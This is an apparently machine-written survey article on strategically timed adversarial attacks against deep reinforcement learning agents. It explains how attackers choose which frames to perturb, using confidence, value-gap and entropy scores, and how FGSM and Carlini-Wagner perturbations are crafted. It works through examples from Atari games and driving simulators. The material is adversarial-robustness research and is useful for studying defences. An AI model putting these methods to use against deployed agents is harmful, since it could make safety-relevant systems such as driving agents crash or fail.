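# Strategically timed attacks on reinforcement learning agents: perturbing only a few critical time steps

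## The agent, the attacker and the budget of time steps

A strategically timed attack is an attempt to make a trained reinforcement learning agent fail by slightly altering what it observes at a few chosen moments. The attacker does not change the agent's program or the environment in which it acts. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which showed in five Atari video games that altering about a quarter of an agent's observations could reduce its reward as much as altering all of them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later needed only one or two alterations in some tasks.

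### What the agent computes

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards instead of worked examples. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single game, and L is the number of time steps in it. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t weighted by γ to the power t, though experiments on games usually report the unweighted sum.

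An agent often has no direct access to the state and instead receives an observation, such as the image on a screen. These attacks exploit that difference by altering the image the agent receives while leaving the game itself unchanged. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that such an alteration affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's decision at that step.

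The value V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s onward if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is its expected return if it first takes action a in s and then follows its policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse a is than the policy's usual behaviour in s. If V(s) is 10 and Q(s, a) is 7, an attacker who induces a in s reduces the agent's expected return by 3.

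In deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes the policy, and the training algorithm determines what the network outputs:

- DQN (deep Q-network) outputs an estimate of Q for every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.
- A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) outputs a probability for every action and an estimate of V.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) outputs action probabilities, or a probability distribution over real-valued actions, and usually has an estimate of V as well.
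- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) outputs a single real-valued action, such as a set of joint torques, and trains a separate network that estimates Q for it.

These differences matter to an attacker who must choose when to attack. The DQN design in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) yields the Q-values of all actions in one pass through the network, so anyone with access to the network can easily compare the best action with the worst. An A3C network doesn't allow this comparison because the design in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) outputs only the action probabilities and a single value for the state. A3C does estimate advantages during training, but the formula in *Collaborative Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) computes them from the rewards that followed the action taken, so it gives no estimates for the other actions.

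### Altering one observation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to a network's input x, computed to change the output. The perturbation size ε is the largest change allowed, measured in some norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the common norms. L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε.

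Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a weighted sum to explain why changes too small to notice can matter. Suppose the sum has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn, which grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε. A standard Atari agent takes four stacked images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs, so tiny shifts can add up to a large change.

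From this argument Goodfellow and colleagues derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes the gradient of the network's training loss J with respect to the input and moves each pixel by ε in the direction the sign indicates. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives its two forms, where y is the correct output and t an output of the attacker's choosing:

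x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)) (any wrong output)

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, t)) (the chosen output t)

The method is quick, needing only one forward and one backward pass. It is also crude, because it does not try to find the smallest change that works.

The Carlini-Wagner method looks for that smallest change. It minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, 0),

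while keeping x + δ a valid image. Z stands for the network's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities, so f falls to zero once no other output scores higher than t. The constant c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one. In their evaluation Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c by binary search and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each. Schott and colleagues put the usual cost at thousands to tens of thousands of backward passes.

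An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it causes any wrong label, but an attack on an agent must reduce its return, and many wrong actions don't. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) notes that three of the six actions in the Atari version of Pong duplicate the other three. A perturbation that switches the agent from "left" to "left and fire" therefore fools the network without affecting the game. An attacker who can perturb only a few steps has good reason to force a specific action. Lin and colleagues choose the action the agent likes least and induce it using the Carlini-Wagner method with an L∞ norm.

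Values of ε are comparable only on the same pixel scale. Lin and colleagues stop the optimiser once the change falls below 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is just under two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. The best-known example from Goodfellow and colleagues also uses 0.007, but there it equals one step because their network rescales its inputs differently.

### Perturbing every step: the uniform attack

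The agent under attack is called the victim, and its policy stays fixed throughout. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) made the first systematic test of such victims in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They trained agents on four Atari games with DQN, A3C and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), and applied FGSM to every observation. FGSM needs a correct answer to push the victim away from, and the games don't provide one, so they treated the action the victim rated highest as correct. DQN picks the action with the highest Q-value, and the gradient of that choice is zero almost everywhere. They therefore replaced the choice with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, but only when crafting the perturbations.

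In many cases, an L∞ perturbation of 0.001 cut the victim's return by half or more. DQN agents were affected most, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one 8-bit step, and Huang and colleagues note that it disappears when the image is converted to 8 bits. The result therefore assumes an attacker who can directly change the numbers entering the network, not just the image on the screen.

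Those experiments were white-box, meaning the attacker had the victim's network parameters. Huang and colleagues also ran black-box attacks, in which the attacker trained a separate policy on the same game, computed perturbations against that policy and fed them to the victim. The attacks did less damage when the attacker knew less, but in most games the damage was still significant even when the separate policy was trained with a different algorithm from the victim's, particularly at larger ε.

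Lin and colleagues called this tactic the uniform attack and criticized it for treating an episode as a set of unrelated images. Rewards are often sparse, and most perturbations come at time steps when the agent's action hardly matters.

### The problem with a budget

Their alternative gives the attacker an attack budget B, the largest number of perturbed steps allowed in one episode. For each step t there is a switch bₜ, equal to 1 if the attacker perturbs that step and 0 if not, and a perturbation δₜ. The attacker then solves:

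minimise the expected return R₁(s̄₁, …, s̄_L) over all bₜ and δₜ

subject to s̄ₜ = sₜ + bₜδₜ, bₜ ∈ {0, 1}, and b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L ≤ B.

Here sₜ is the true observation and s̄ₜ is the one the victim receives. Lin and colleagues intend B to be far smaller than L. The attack rate, which many experiments report instead of B, is the number of perturbed steps divided by the total number of steps in the episode. The uniform attack has an attack rate of 100%.

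At each time step the attacker either perturbs the observation or leaves it alone, so an episode of L steps has 2^L possible schedules. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari test suite, reports that a game of Pong can last 10,000 time steps or more, and 2^10,000 has 3,011 digits. A tight budget leaves far fewer schedules. For a 10,000-step game, there are about 50 million with B = 2 and just 10,000 with B = 1. Choosing among them is still hard, because a perturbation that changes the victim's action also changes all later observations. The attacker therefore cannot score step 500 without knowing what happened at step 499, and cannot replay a live game to try another schedule.

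Lin and colleagues gave up on an exact solution and split the problem into "when to attack", which selects the time steps to perturb, and "how to attack", which determines the perturbations. They choose the time steps using a score of how strongly the victim prefers one action over another, and craft the perturbations with the Carlini-Wagner method. Sun and colleagues keep this division but focus mostly on timing, using existing methods to craft the perturbations.

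A state is decisive if a wrong action there loses much return, whatever caused the error. It is fragile if a perturbation of the allowed size can change the victim's action. The attacker needs states that are both. Choosing the time steps before the perturbations is convenient, but it may use the budget on decisive states that are not fragile.

### Why an attacker would hold back

The usual reason for attacking only a few time steps is to avoid detection. Lin and colleagues argue that an attacker who perturbs every observation is more likely to be noticed, and Sun and colleagues add that the agent could then correct the crafted inputs. Lin and colleagues ran no detector to test this. The argument also assumes an attacker who acts rarely but has permanent access, since recognising the right moment requires following the whole episode and being able to alter the input at any step. Most timing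 rules also need the victim's outputs or a good substitute for them. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and assumes that an attacker can typically record the victim's states, actions and rewards. The assumption about rewards is doubtful because, as Schott and colleagues observe, agents use the reward function only in training, so a deployed agent may emit no reward signal to record.

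Another reason to attack only a few time steps is the time it takes to compute a perturbation. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) reports an attack that exceeded the time limit, so its perturbation was not ready for the next observations. The Carlini-Wagner method needs thousands of passes and looks even less suited to a fast game. But this is a reason to compute few perturbations, and an attacker can apply the same perturbation at many steps. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), Kos and Song computed a new FGSM perturbation only at every tenth frame of Pong and reused it in between, and the attack worked as well as when they computed one at every frame. Choosing moments carefully can even increase the computation, if the attacker has to simulate the future at every step to decide whether to attack. This reason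 also assumes the same continuous access, as well as hardware fast enough to keep pace with the victim.

Finally, an attacker might have access only briefly. In the notation above, every switch outside some window would then be fixed at 0. This is stricter than a budget, which lets the attacker spread B steps anywhere in the episode. *CIVA* (2026), a study of agents that act on a learned model of their visual surroundings, comes close with an attack that starts at a set onset time but may then perturb every frame until the episode ends. Lin and colleagues and Sun and colleagues let the attacker choose steps from the whole episode, so their attacks perturb few steps but assume access throughout.

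### Pong and the other test environments

Pong is the most convenient running example. The victim controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left. According to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, a side scores a point when the ball gets past the other's paddle. The first to 21 points wins. The return is the victim's score minus the computer's, so it runs from −21 to 21. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of a game lost 6 to 21, which has a return of −15.

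Lin and colleagues illustrate an episode of the game that shows why timing matters. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far from the paddle, had no effect on the reward. At step 84, when the ball was close, a perturbation changed the victim's action from "up" to "down", and the victim missed the ball.

A single miss in Pong also has a limited effect. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that only the ball's momentum and the paddle positions carry over from one round to the next, so a perturbation has very little effect on the total reward. If a victim that would have won 21–0 misses once, it wins 21–1 and its return drops from 21 to 20. Reducing its return to −21 takes 21 separate misses. Sun and colleagues report that two perturbed steps suffice in Pong, which is plausible for a single point but hardly for a full game.

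Other Atari games in these experiments include Breakout, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Qbert, Space Invaders and Chopper Command. The experiments also use two simulators. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the victim moves a simulated body with real-valued actions, so there is no short list of actions to rank. In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, a single wrong turn of the wheel can cause a collision and end the episode.

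## Choosing moments by the victim's confidence and value estimates

The easiest way to choose a moment is to compute a score from the victim's outputs at every step and perturb the observation when the score crosses a threshold. The attacker needs no simulator and trains nothing, since the victim's network already produces most of the numbers required. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers tried three such scores on Atari agents, based on how strongly the victim prefers one action, how much return it predicts, and how evenly it spreads probability across actions. A related measure, the value gap, comes from earlier work on how one agent can teach another.

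### The action-preference score

Lin and colleagues take the victim's probability for its most preferred action and subtract its probability for its least preferred one. An A3C network outputs these probabilities directly, so the score is

c(sₜ) = max over a of π(sₜ, a) − min over a of π(sₜ, a).

The attacker perturbs step t if the score c(sₜ) is at least β, a threshold set in advance. The score is 0 when the victim gives all actions equal probability and close to 1 when it puts nearly all its probability on one action. The method assumes that a well-trained agent strongly prefers one action when a wrong choice would reduce its reward, and has little preference otherwise. In Pong, the score is low while the ball is far away and rises as the ball nears the paddle.

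The score compares the same two actions that a successful strike swaps, since the perturbation aims at the least preferred one.

Lin and colleagues tested the rule on DQN and A3C agents in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. They ran the attack on each agent with a range of β values and measured the attack rate and average return for each value. A lower β makes the attacker attack more often. The lowest attack rate that reduced the return as much as the uniform attack did was, on average, 25% of the steps.

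The experiment compares the timed attack with perturbing every step, not with perturbing the same number of steps at random, so it doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Some of the reduction in perturbed steps could come from redundancy in perturbing every step. If altering a random quarter of the observations made the victim fail just as badly, choosing steps by the score would have no benefit. That seems unlikely in Pong, where most frames are idle, but the 25% figure alone doesn't rule it out.

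### The temperature problem for Q-values

For a DQN agent, Lin and colleagues first convert the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax,

p(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σₖ exp(Q(s, k)/T),

and then subtract the smallest from the largest as before. The temperature T controls how sharply the softmax separates the actions. They set T = 1 in all their experiments. This looks like a technical detail, but it can change which moments the attacker picks.

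For example, a state A might have three actions with Q-values of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.20. At T = 1, the exponentials are 2.460, 2.411 and 1.221, which sum to 6.092. The probabilities are 0.404, 0.396 and 0.200, and the score is about 0.20. At T = 0.1, dividing by T turns the Q-values into 9, 8.8 and 2, so the probabilities become 0.550, 0.450 and 0.0005, and the score rises to 0.55. An attacker with β = 0.5 would therefore attack at T = 0.1 but not at T = 1, even though the state and the victim are the same.

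If every score simply rose or fell together, the attacker could compensate by moving β. But the order of the states can change too. Suppose a state B has Q-values of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The scores for the two states are then:

| Temperature T | Score in A (0.90, 0.88, 0.20) | Score in B (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.023 | 0.013 | A |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | A |
| 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.42 | about equal |
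| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.95 | B |
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 1.00 | B |

At high temperatures the score is approximately (max Q − min Q)/(nT), where n is the number of actions, so it ranks states by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, which is 0.70 in A and 0.40 in B. At low temperatures the worst action's probability is practically zero, and the score depends mainly on the gap between the two highest Q-values, which is 0.02 in A and 0.40 in B. A therefore scores higher at T = 1 and B scores higher at T = 0.1, and changing β cannot reverse either ranking.

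Which order is better depends on how much control the attacker has over the victim's action. If it can force the worst action, A is the better target because the victim loses 0.70 of expected return there and only 0.40 in B. If it can only push the victim off its first choice, the victim in A will probably take the second-best action and lose only 0.02, while in B it loses 0.40 with either wrong action.

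The second-best action in A is also likely the easiest to induce, since its Q-value is only 0.02 lower. A crude perturbation may change the victim's action but do almost no harm. Targeting the least preferred action avoids this problem, but the perturbation must then overcome a difference of 0.70 within the same size limit. The preference score doesn't show whether it can.

The score also depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every Q-value by ten has the same effect as dividing T by ten. With T fixed at 1, the distribution is therefore sharp in a game where Q-values differ by several points and nearly flat in one where they differ by hundredths.

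### The value gap

An attacker can avoid the temperature by leaving the Q-values as they are. The value gap is

I(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a).

The gap between the highest and lowest Q-values is 0.70 in A and 0.40 in B at any temperature. If the Q-values are accurate and the victim always takes its highest-valued action, this gap is the expected return the victim would lose by taking the worst action once.

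The measure was in use well before attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied a trained agent that can recommend actions to a beginner at most n times. They called I(s) the importance of a state and had the teacher give advice when it reached a threshold t. They credit the formula to J. A. Clouse, whose 1996 thesis used it to estimate a learner's confidence. Torrey and Taylor computed it from the teacher's fully trained Q-function, where they considered it a better guide to how much the state matters.

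A teacher with n pieces of advice has much the same problem as an attacker with B perturbed steps, except that the teacher wants to prevent the worst mistakes and the attacker wants to cause them. The teaching experiments also compare different schedules under the same budget, a control that Lin and colleagues lacked. In Pac-Man, the budget was 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the steps in one well-played episode, while the student trained for 1,000 episodes. "Early advising" used the budget at the start, and "importance advising" saved it for states with a large value gap.

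The results depended on the student. When the student used seven carefully designed features of the game, early advice made no significant difference to how fast it learned, but the same amount of advice in high-gap states did. A student with a simpler set of 16 features benefited from both schedules, and slightly more from advice in high-gap states. When the teacher and the student used different learning algorithms, the two schedules were sometimes statistically indistinguishable. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the most effective one, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

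Another of their schedules, "mistake correcting", did even better in Pac-Man. It gives advice only if the state is important and the student has announced a wrong action, because advice is wasted on a student who was about to act correctly, even in an important state. The value gap has the same limitation for an attacker, since it doesn't show whether the victim's action in a decisive state is easy to change.

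### Striking when the victim expects reward

In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song choose when to attack by the value estimate V(s) instead of by comparing actions. Their attacker perturbs a frame when the victim's estimate, computed on the unaltered image, exceeds a threshold, aiming to disrupt the agent when it is about to earn reward. With an A3C victim, this estimate requires no extra computation, but the attacker needs access to the network's value output, which the agent needs for training but not for acting.

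Kos and Song tested the rule on an A3C agent in Pong, using FGSM perturbations of size 0.001 and a value threshold of 1.4. A point in Pong is worth 1, so the threshold selects moments when the agent expects to win more than one point net, after discounting. The attack made about 120 injections per episode and was much more effective than perturbing every tenth frame, which took about 125 injections.

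The similar counts make this a better test of timing than a comparison with the uniform attack. However, part of the advantage might come from perturbing several frames in a row. Value estimates tend to change gradually from frame to frame, so the guided strikes probably came in runs. The fixed schedule left nine clean frames after each strike, which gave a paddle that had moved the wrong way time to recover. Random bursts of the same length would have separated the effect of timing from that of consecutive strikes. The experiment also covers only one game and one training algorithm.

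The study's other schedule reuses the last perturbation on those nine frames, so it perturbs every frame while computing no more perturbations than an attack on only every tenth frame. It matched the uniform attack, whereas attacking only every tenth frame was not very effective, which supports the idea that continuity matters.

Unlike the other scores, the value estimate V depends on the Q-values themselves, not just on the differences between them. Adding 1 to every Q-value in state A raises V by 1 but leaves the preference score and the value gap unchanged. A threshold on V therefore selects moments when the agent is doing well, whether or not its next action matters.

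### Striking when the action distribution has low entropy

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, set out to find how little an attacker needs. They limited the number of altered pixels as well as the number of altered frames, and they worked without the victim's parameters. Their timing score is the normalised Shannon entropy of the action distribution,

ζₜ = −Σₐ p(a) log p(a) / log m,

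where m is the number of actions. It is close to 0 when the victim is nearly certain and equals 1 when all actions are equally likely. The attacker strikes when ζₜ is below a threshold ζ*, so this is again an attack on confident moments.

Entropy takes every action into account, whereas the preference score uses only two, so they can rank states differently. A state with action probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 has a preference score of 0.50 and an entropy of 0.63, while one with probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 has a preference score of 0.55 and an entropy of 0.75. An attacker would choose the second state by preference score but the first by entropy. Both scores also count duplicate actions, such as those among Pong's six, as separate alternatives. If a Pong victim puts all its probability on moving up but splits it evenly between two actions that do so, its preference score is only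 0.50 and its entropy is 0.39.

To craft a perturbation, Qu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps the best of a set of candidate solutions and produces new ones by mixing and mutating them. Each candidate specifies which pixels to change and by how much. The search maximises

D = (highest probability of any other action) − (probability of the original action),

with both probabilities measured on the altered image. Once D is positive, a victim that takes its most probable action must have switched. The search allows up to 400 evaluations per frame. It needs no gradients, but the attacker must be able to query the victim repeatedly and see its action probabilities, which is more than an outsider watching the agent play would see. The change also has no particular target, so it can end in a harmless second-best action.

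The experiments covered Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and Beam Rider. The victims were trained with DQN, PPO, and two relatives of A3C, A2C and ACKTR. With four altered pixels per attacked frame, the return of the PPO, A2C and ACKTR agents in Breakout fell to zero once the threshold exceeded 0.3. In Qbert, every agent scored below 2,000 once the threshold exceeded 0.6, including the PPO agent, which had scored 14,000 without an attack.

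A DQN agent's score in Breakout dropped from 224 points to 13.7 when the attacker altered a single pixel in an average of six frames per episode. Episodes averaged about 535 frames, so the attacker altered roughly 1% of them. A PPO agent in the same game also lost much of its return when the attacker altered 27 frames.

The rules of Breakout help explain the small number. The player has five lives and loses one each time the paddle misses the ball, so six well-placed errors are about enough to end the game, and nearly every strike must have made the player lose a life. The attacker could also give the altered pixel any brightness value, so the attack is under an L0 limit instead of an L∞ one, and the change can be quite visible.

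The attack rate is harder to interpret in such games because a successful attack shortens the episode. Qu and colleagues found that total frames fell as attacked frames rose, most clearly in Breakout. The same six attacked frames would be a smaller percentage of the longer game the victim would otherwise have played.

Their DQN results also show the temperature problem in practice. In Pong and Seaquest, the DQN agents seemed unaffected as the threshold rose, until it was close to 1. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the softmax they had to add to the Q-values, which left far fewer frames below any given threshold. A flat curve like this can look like robustness when the attacker has perturbed very few frames. Temperature has the same effect in the example above. At T = 1, states A and B have entropies of 0.96 and 0.98, so an attacker using a threshold of 0.9 attacks neither, even though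 a wrong action in A can lose 0.70. At T = 0.1, their entropies are 0.63 and 0.16, so the same attacker attacks both.

It is difficult to compare the robustness of different training algorithms. Lin and colleagues found DQN agents more vulnerable than A3C agents in most of their games, except Pong, and suggested that stronger agents may be more robust. Qu and colleagues disagree that a high score guarantees robustness. In Space Invaders, their A2C agent outscored their DQN agent when neither was attacked, but its return fell faster as the attack altered more pixels.

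Neither study compared confident moments with random ones. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) did so in a different setting. The victim learned to drive a simulated car by imitating recorded demonstrations. In some of these, the attacker had added a small patch only to frames where the demonstrator accelerated, so the victim learned to accelerate whenever it saw the patch. At run time the attacker could show the patch 100 times per episode, either at random steps or in states with entropy below 0.005 where the victim was about to do something other than accelerate.

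In the red-patch experiment, the average return was 833 without an attack, 795 with random timing and −4,732 with entropy timing. The last average has a standard error of 1,179 over 100 runs, so individual runs varied widely. A subtler patch of random noise gave averages of 858, 842 and 577 in the same three conditions. The red patch produced acceleration in 96% of test images, so nearly every state was vulnerable, and the difference between the schedules must come largely from when the attacker used the patch.

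Entropy may not explain all of the advantage over random timing, however. Kalra and colleagues report that 5% of the acceleration frames made up 2.31% of the data, so the demonstrator was accelerating about 46% of the time. If the victim drove similarly, nearly half of the random strikes targeted an action it was already taking. The entropy version excluded those steps. A random schedule with the same exclusion would have shown how much entropy itself adds. Their discussion also describes the chosen states as having "high uncertainty", but the rule selects states with low uncertainty.

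### Keeping within a budget

A threshold on the preference score doesn't limit how often the attacker strikes. With β fixed, the number of strikes depends on how often the victim is confident, and lowering β to get more strikes in one game may produce hundreds in another. Sun and colleagues raised this objection in 2020, along with two others: the score considers only the current step, and it requires a finite list of actions.

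The simplest remedy is a counter. Torrey and Taylor's teacher stops after giving n pieces of advice, and Kalra and colleagues stop after B uses of the patch. A counter enforces the limit but makes the threshold harder to choose. If the threshold is too low, the attacker uses up its attacks on mediocre moments in the opening seconds. With a threshold of 0, Torrey and Taylor's importance rule becomes early advising. If the threshold is too high, the episode may end with most of the attacks unused. The best value depends on scores the attacker hasn't seen yet, so the attacker must find it through trial runs on the same victim or a good copy.

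*Learning to Attack* (2026) adjusts the threshold during the attack to suit the budget. It concerns contextual bandits, a simpler setting in which the agent's actions don't affect what it sees next. The score combines the regret gap, which is related to the value gap, with the chance that a perturbation will change the action and how much the defence is predicted to trust the input. The method estimates the chance of success from earlier attempts in similar situations. Including this chance addresses the weakness of using the value gap alone, but the method has to make some attempts before it can estimate it.

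### Use as baselines since 2020

The main experiments with these scores on Atari agents are now six years old or more, and the victims were the standard agents of that time. The scores remain in use, mostly as older methods for new attacks to beat. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* includes both the rule of Lin and colleagues, labelled S-T, and that of Kos and Song, labelled Skip. Its own method, AAT, trains a sequence model to generate each perturbation in light of earlier ones. In Breakout the average returns were as follows, where lower means a more damaging attack:

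| Attack | DQN, white-box | PPO, white-box | DQN, black-box | PPO, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 355.8 | 426.6 | 355.8 | 426.6 |
| FGSM | 34.3 | 40.6 | 118.3 | 130.3 |
| Skip | 31.5 | 38.4 | 88.5 | 95.4 |
| S-T | 57.7 | 44.4 | 68.3 | 69.2 |
| AAT | 6.6 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 20.2 |

The paper concludes that the timing rules have trouble locating critical frames and setting thresholds, but its results are more favorable to them. Skip did slightly more damage than FGSM to three of the four victims in the white-box tests, and S-T did considerably more damage than FGSM to all four in the black-box tests. S-T's black-box advantage may come more from the perturbation than from the timing, since Lin and colleagues designed their attack around the Carlini-Wagner method, which the paper credits for another baseline's stable black-box performance.

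The comparison also reports returns without attack rates, and a timing rule should be judged on both. A return of 57.7 would be excellent if the attack perturbed 5% of steps and poor if it perturbed 90%. It is also unclear exactly which rule S-T follows. The paper says it uses a value function over several steps to measure the difference between the agent's best and worst actions, whereas Lin and colleagues defined a difference in probabilities at a single step.

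Other recent work cites these scores mainly for their shortcomings. *Optimized Adversarial Tactics for Disrupting Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that finding a suitable threshold takes repeated testing in every new scenario, and avoids using one by simulating an attack from each possible starting step. *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Krish and Rahmati, 2025) reports that attacking at scattered key moments sometimes does too little damage.

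Some evaluations ignore the victim's outputs when choosing which steps to perturb. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a robustness benchmark for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, cites the attack of Lin and colleagues as related work but tests only fixed schedules, which perturb every frame, half of the episode, or frames at regular intervals. Fixed schedules are easy to reproduce and need no threshold, but they don't measure how much damage an attacker could do by choosing the same number of steps well.

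## What one wrong action costs, and when the scores mislead

An attacker uses a timing score as a proxy for the return the victim would lose by taking a wrong action. This loss can be defined exactly, and a short calculation shows how the losses from several wrong actions add up over an episode. The same calculation explains why attacking the highest-scoring steps can miss most of the possible damage.

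### Adding up the cost of a schedule

If the victim takes a wrong action a′ once in state s and then follows its own policy to the end of the episode, it loses V(s) − Q(s, a′) in expected return. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an identity for the difference in return between any two policies. The identity applies here because a victim under attack behaves like a second policy that differs from the original only at the perturbed steps.

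To derive it, let V be the value function of the victim when nobody attacks it, and write down the following quantity for each step t of the attacked episode:

γ^t [rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

Summing these adds each new state's value in one step and subtracts it in the next, leaving only the discounted rewards and −V(s₀). The sum is therefore the attacked return minus the return the victim could expect at the start.

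Given the state and the action, rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) averages Q(sₜ, aₜ), so each term averages γ^t times the advantage of the action taken. At an unperturbed step the victim draws its action from its own policy, and the advantage averages zero because V is the average of Q under that policy. Only the perturbed steps remain:

loss = E[ Σ over perturbed steps t of γ^t (V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, a′ₜ)) ]

Kakade and Langford rewrite the discounted sum as an average over the states the second policy visits, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). The states sₜ are the ones the victim reaches under attack.

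Sun and colleagues objected that the action-preference score is based only on the current step. This objection only partly applies to an accurate value gap. Q(s, a′) includes everything that follows from the error, even a crash ten steps later, but it leaves out the rest of the attack because it is defined for a victim that acts normally from the next step on.

If the attacker can perturb only one step, the best moment is the one with the largest discounted value gap, provided the attacker can force the worst action and knows which moments are still to come. With a larger budget of B steps, the loss can't exceed B times the largest value gap among the states the attacker can steer the agent into. An error at a step with a large value gap does a lot of damage, but a step with a small gap can still be useful to the attacker, because an error there may lead to a state with a much larger gap.

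Kakade and Langford described a similar problem in training, which they called a "measure mismatch". The possible improvements to a policy can look small in the states it usually visits but be large in the states a better policy would visit. For an attacker, the damaging errors may lie in states the victim never enters on its own.

*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) uses the word "myopic" for an attacker that treats each step as a separate problem, ignoring how each choice changes the states in which it makes later ones. This attacker alters the victim's action directly. At each step, it chooses the change that minimises the reward from then on, assuming the victim takes its normal actions afterwards. This is the same as maximising the reward lost to that one change.

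If the victim wins every rally that the attacker leaves alone and rewards are not discounted, each of the first 20 misses in a game of Pong lowers the victim's return by 1. At 0–20 the victim would still win 21–20, but another miss ends the game and lowers the return by 22, which is the lost point plus the 21 points the victim would have scored. Together, the 21 misses lower the return by 42, from 21 to −21. The value estimates of a victim trained with γ = 0.99 would reflect little of the final miss's larger effect, since a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its undiscounted value.

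### A tree in which both scores fail

Yu, Chen and Lin (2023), in *Learning key steps to attack deep reinforcement learning agents*, constructed a small example in which the victim is optimal, its Q-values are exact, and both the preference score and a threshold on value still choose badly. The victim goes left or right three times, at steps 0, 1 and 2, and receives a reward only at the end:

| First two moves | Reward if it then goes left | Reward if it then goes right |
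|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 1 | −1 |
| Left, right | 0.99 | −1 |
| Right, left | 0 | −1 |
| Right, right | 1 | −10 |

The discount factor is 0.9, so at the start the final reward is discounted by a factor of 0.9² = 0.81. The victim can get a reward of 1 whether it goes left or right at step 0, so both actions have a Q-value of 0.81. It breaks the tie by going left and then goes left twice more, for a discounted return of 0.81. With only two actions, a successful perturbation always switches the victim to the other one. The attacker has a budget of two perturbations.

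The best schedule perturbs steps 0 and 2. The first perturbation sends the victim right, which by itself loses no return. The victim then chooses right again, because that way leads to a reward of 1. The second perturbation sends it right once more, and the episode ends with a reward of −10. The victim's discounted return is −8.1, a loss of 8.91. The identity gives the same loss, with 0 from step 0 and 0.81 × (1 − (−10)) = 8.91 from step 2.

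Both scores select steps 1 and 2. On the victim's normal path, the highest Q-value is 0.81 at step 0, 0.9 at step 1 and 1 at step 2, and the gap between the two actions' Q-values is 0, then 0.009, then 2. Perturbing step 1 reduces the discounted return by 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.891) = 0.0081 and moves the victim to a branch where the gap at step 2 is 1.99. Perturbing step 2 then reduces the return by another 0.81 × 1.99 = 1.6119. The victim ends at −1 with a discounted return of −0.81, and the total loss of 1.62 is again the sum of the two reductions.

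The identity also gives the loss for every other schedule:

| Perturbed steps | Final reward | Discounted one-step costs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.0081 | 0.0081 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0 and 2 | −10 | 0 + 8.91 | 8.91 |
| 1 and 2 | −1 | 0.0081 + 1.6119 | 1.62 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | −1 | 0 + 0.81 + 0.81 | 1.62 |

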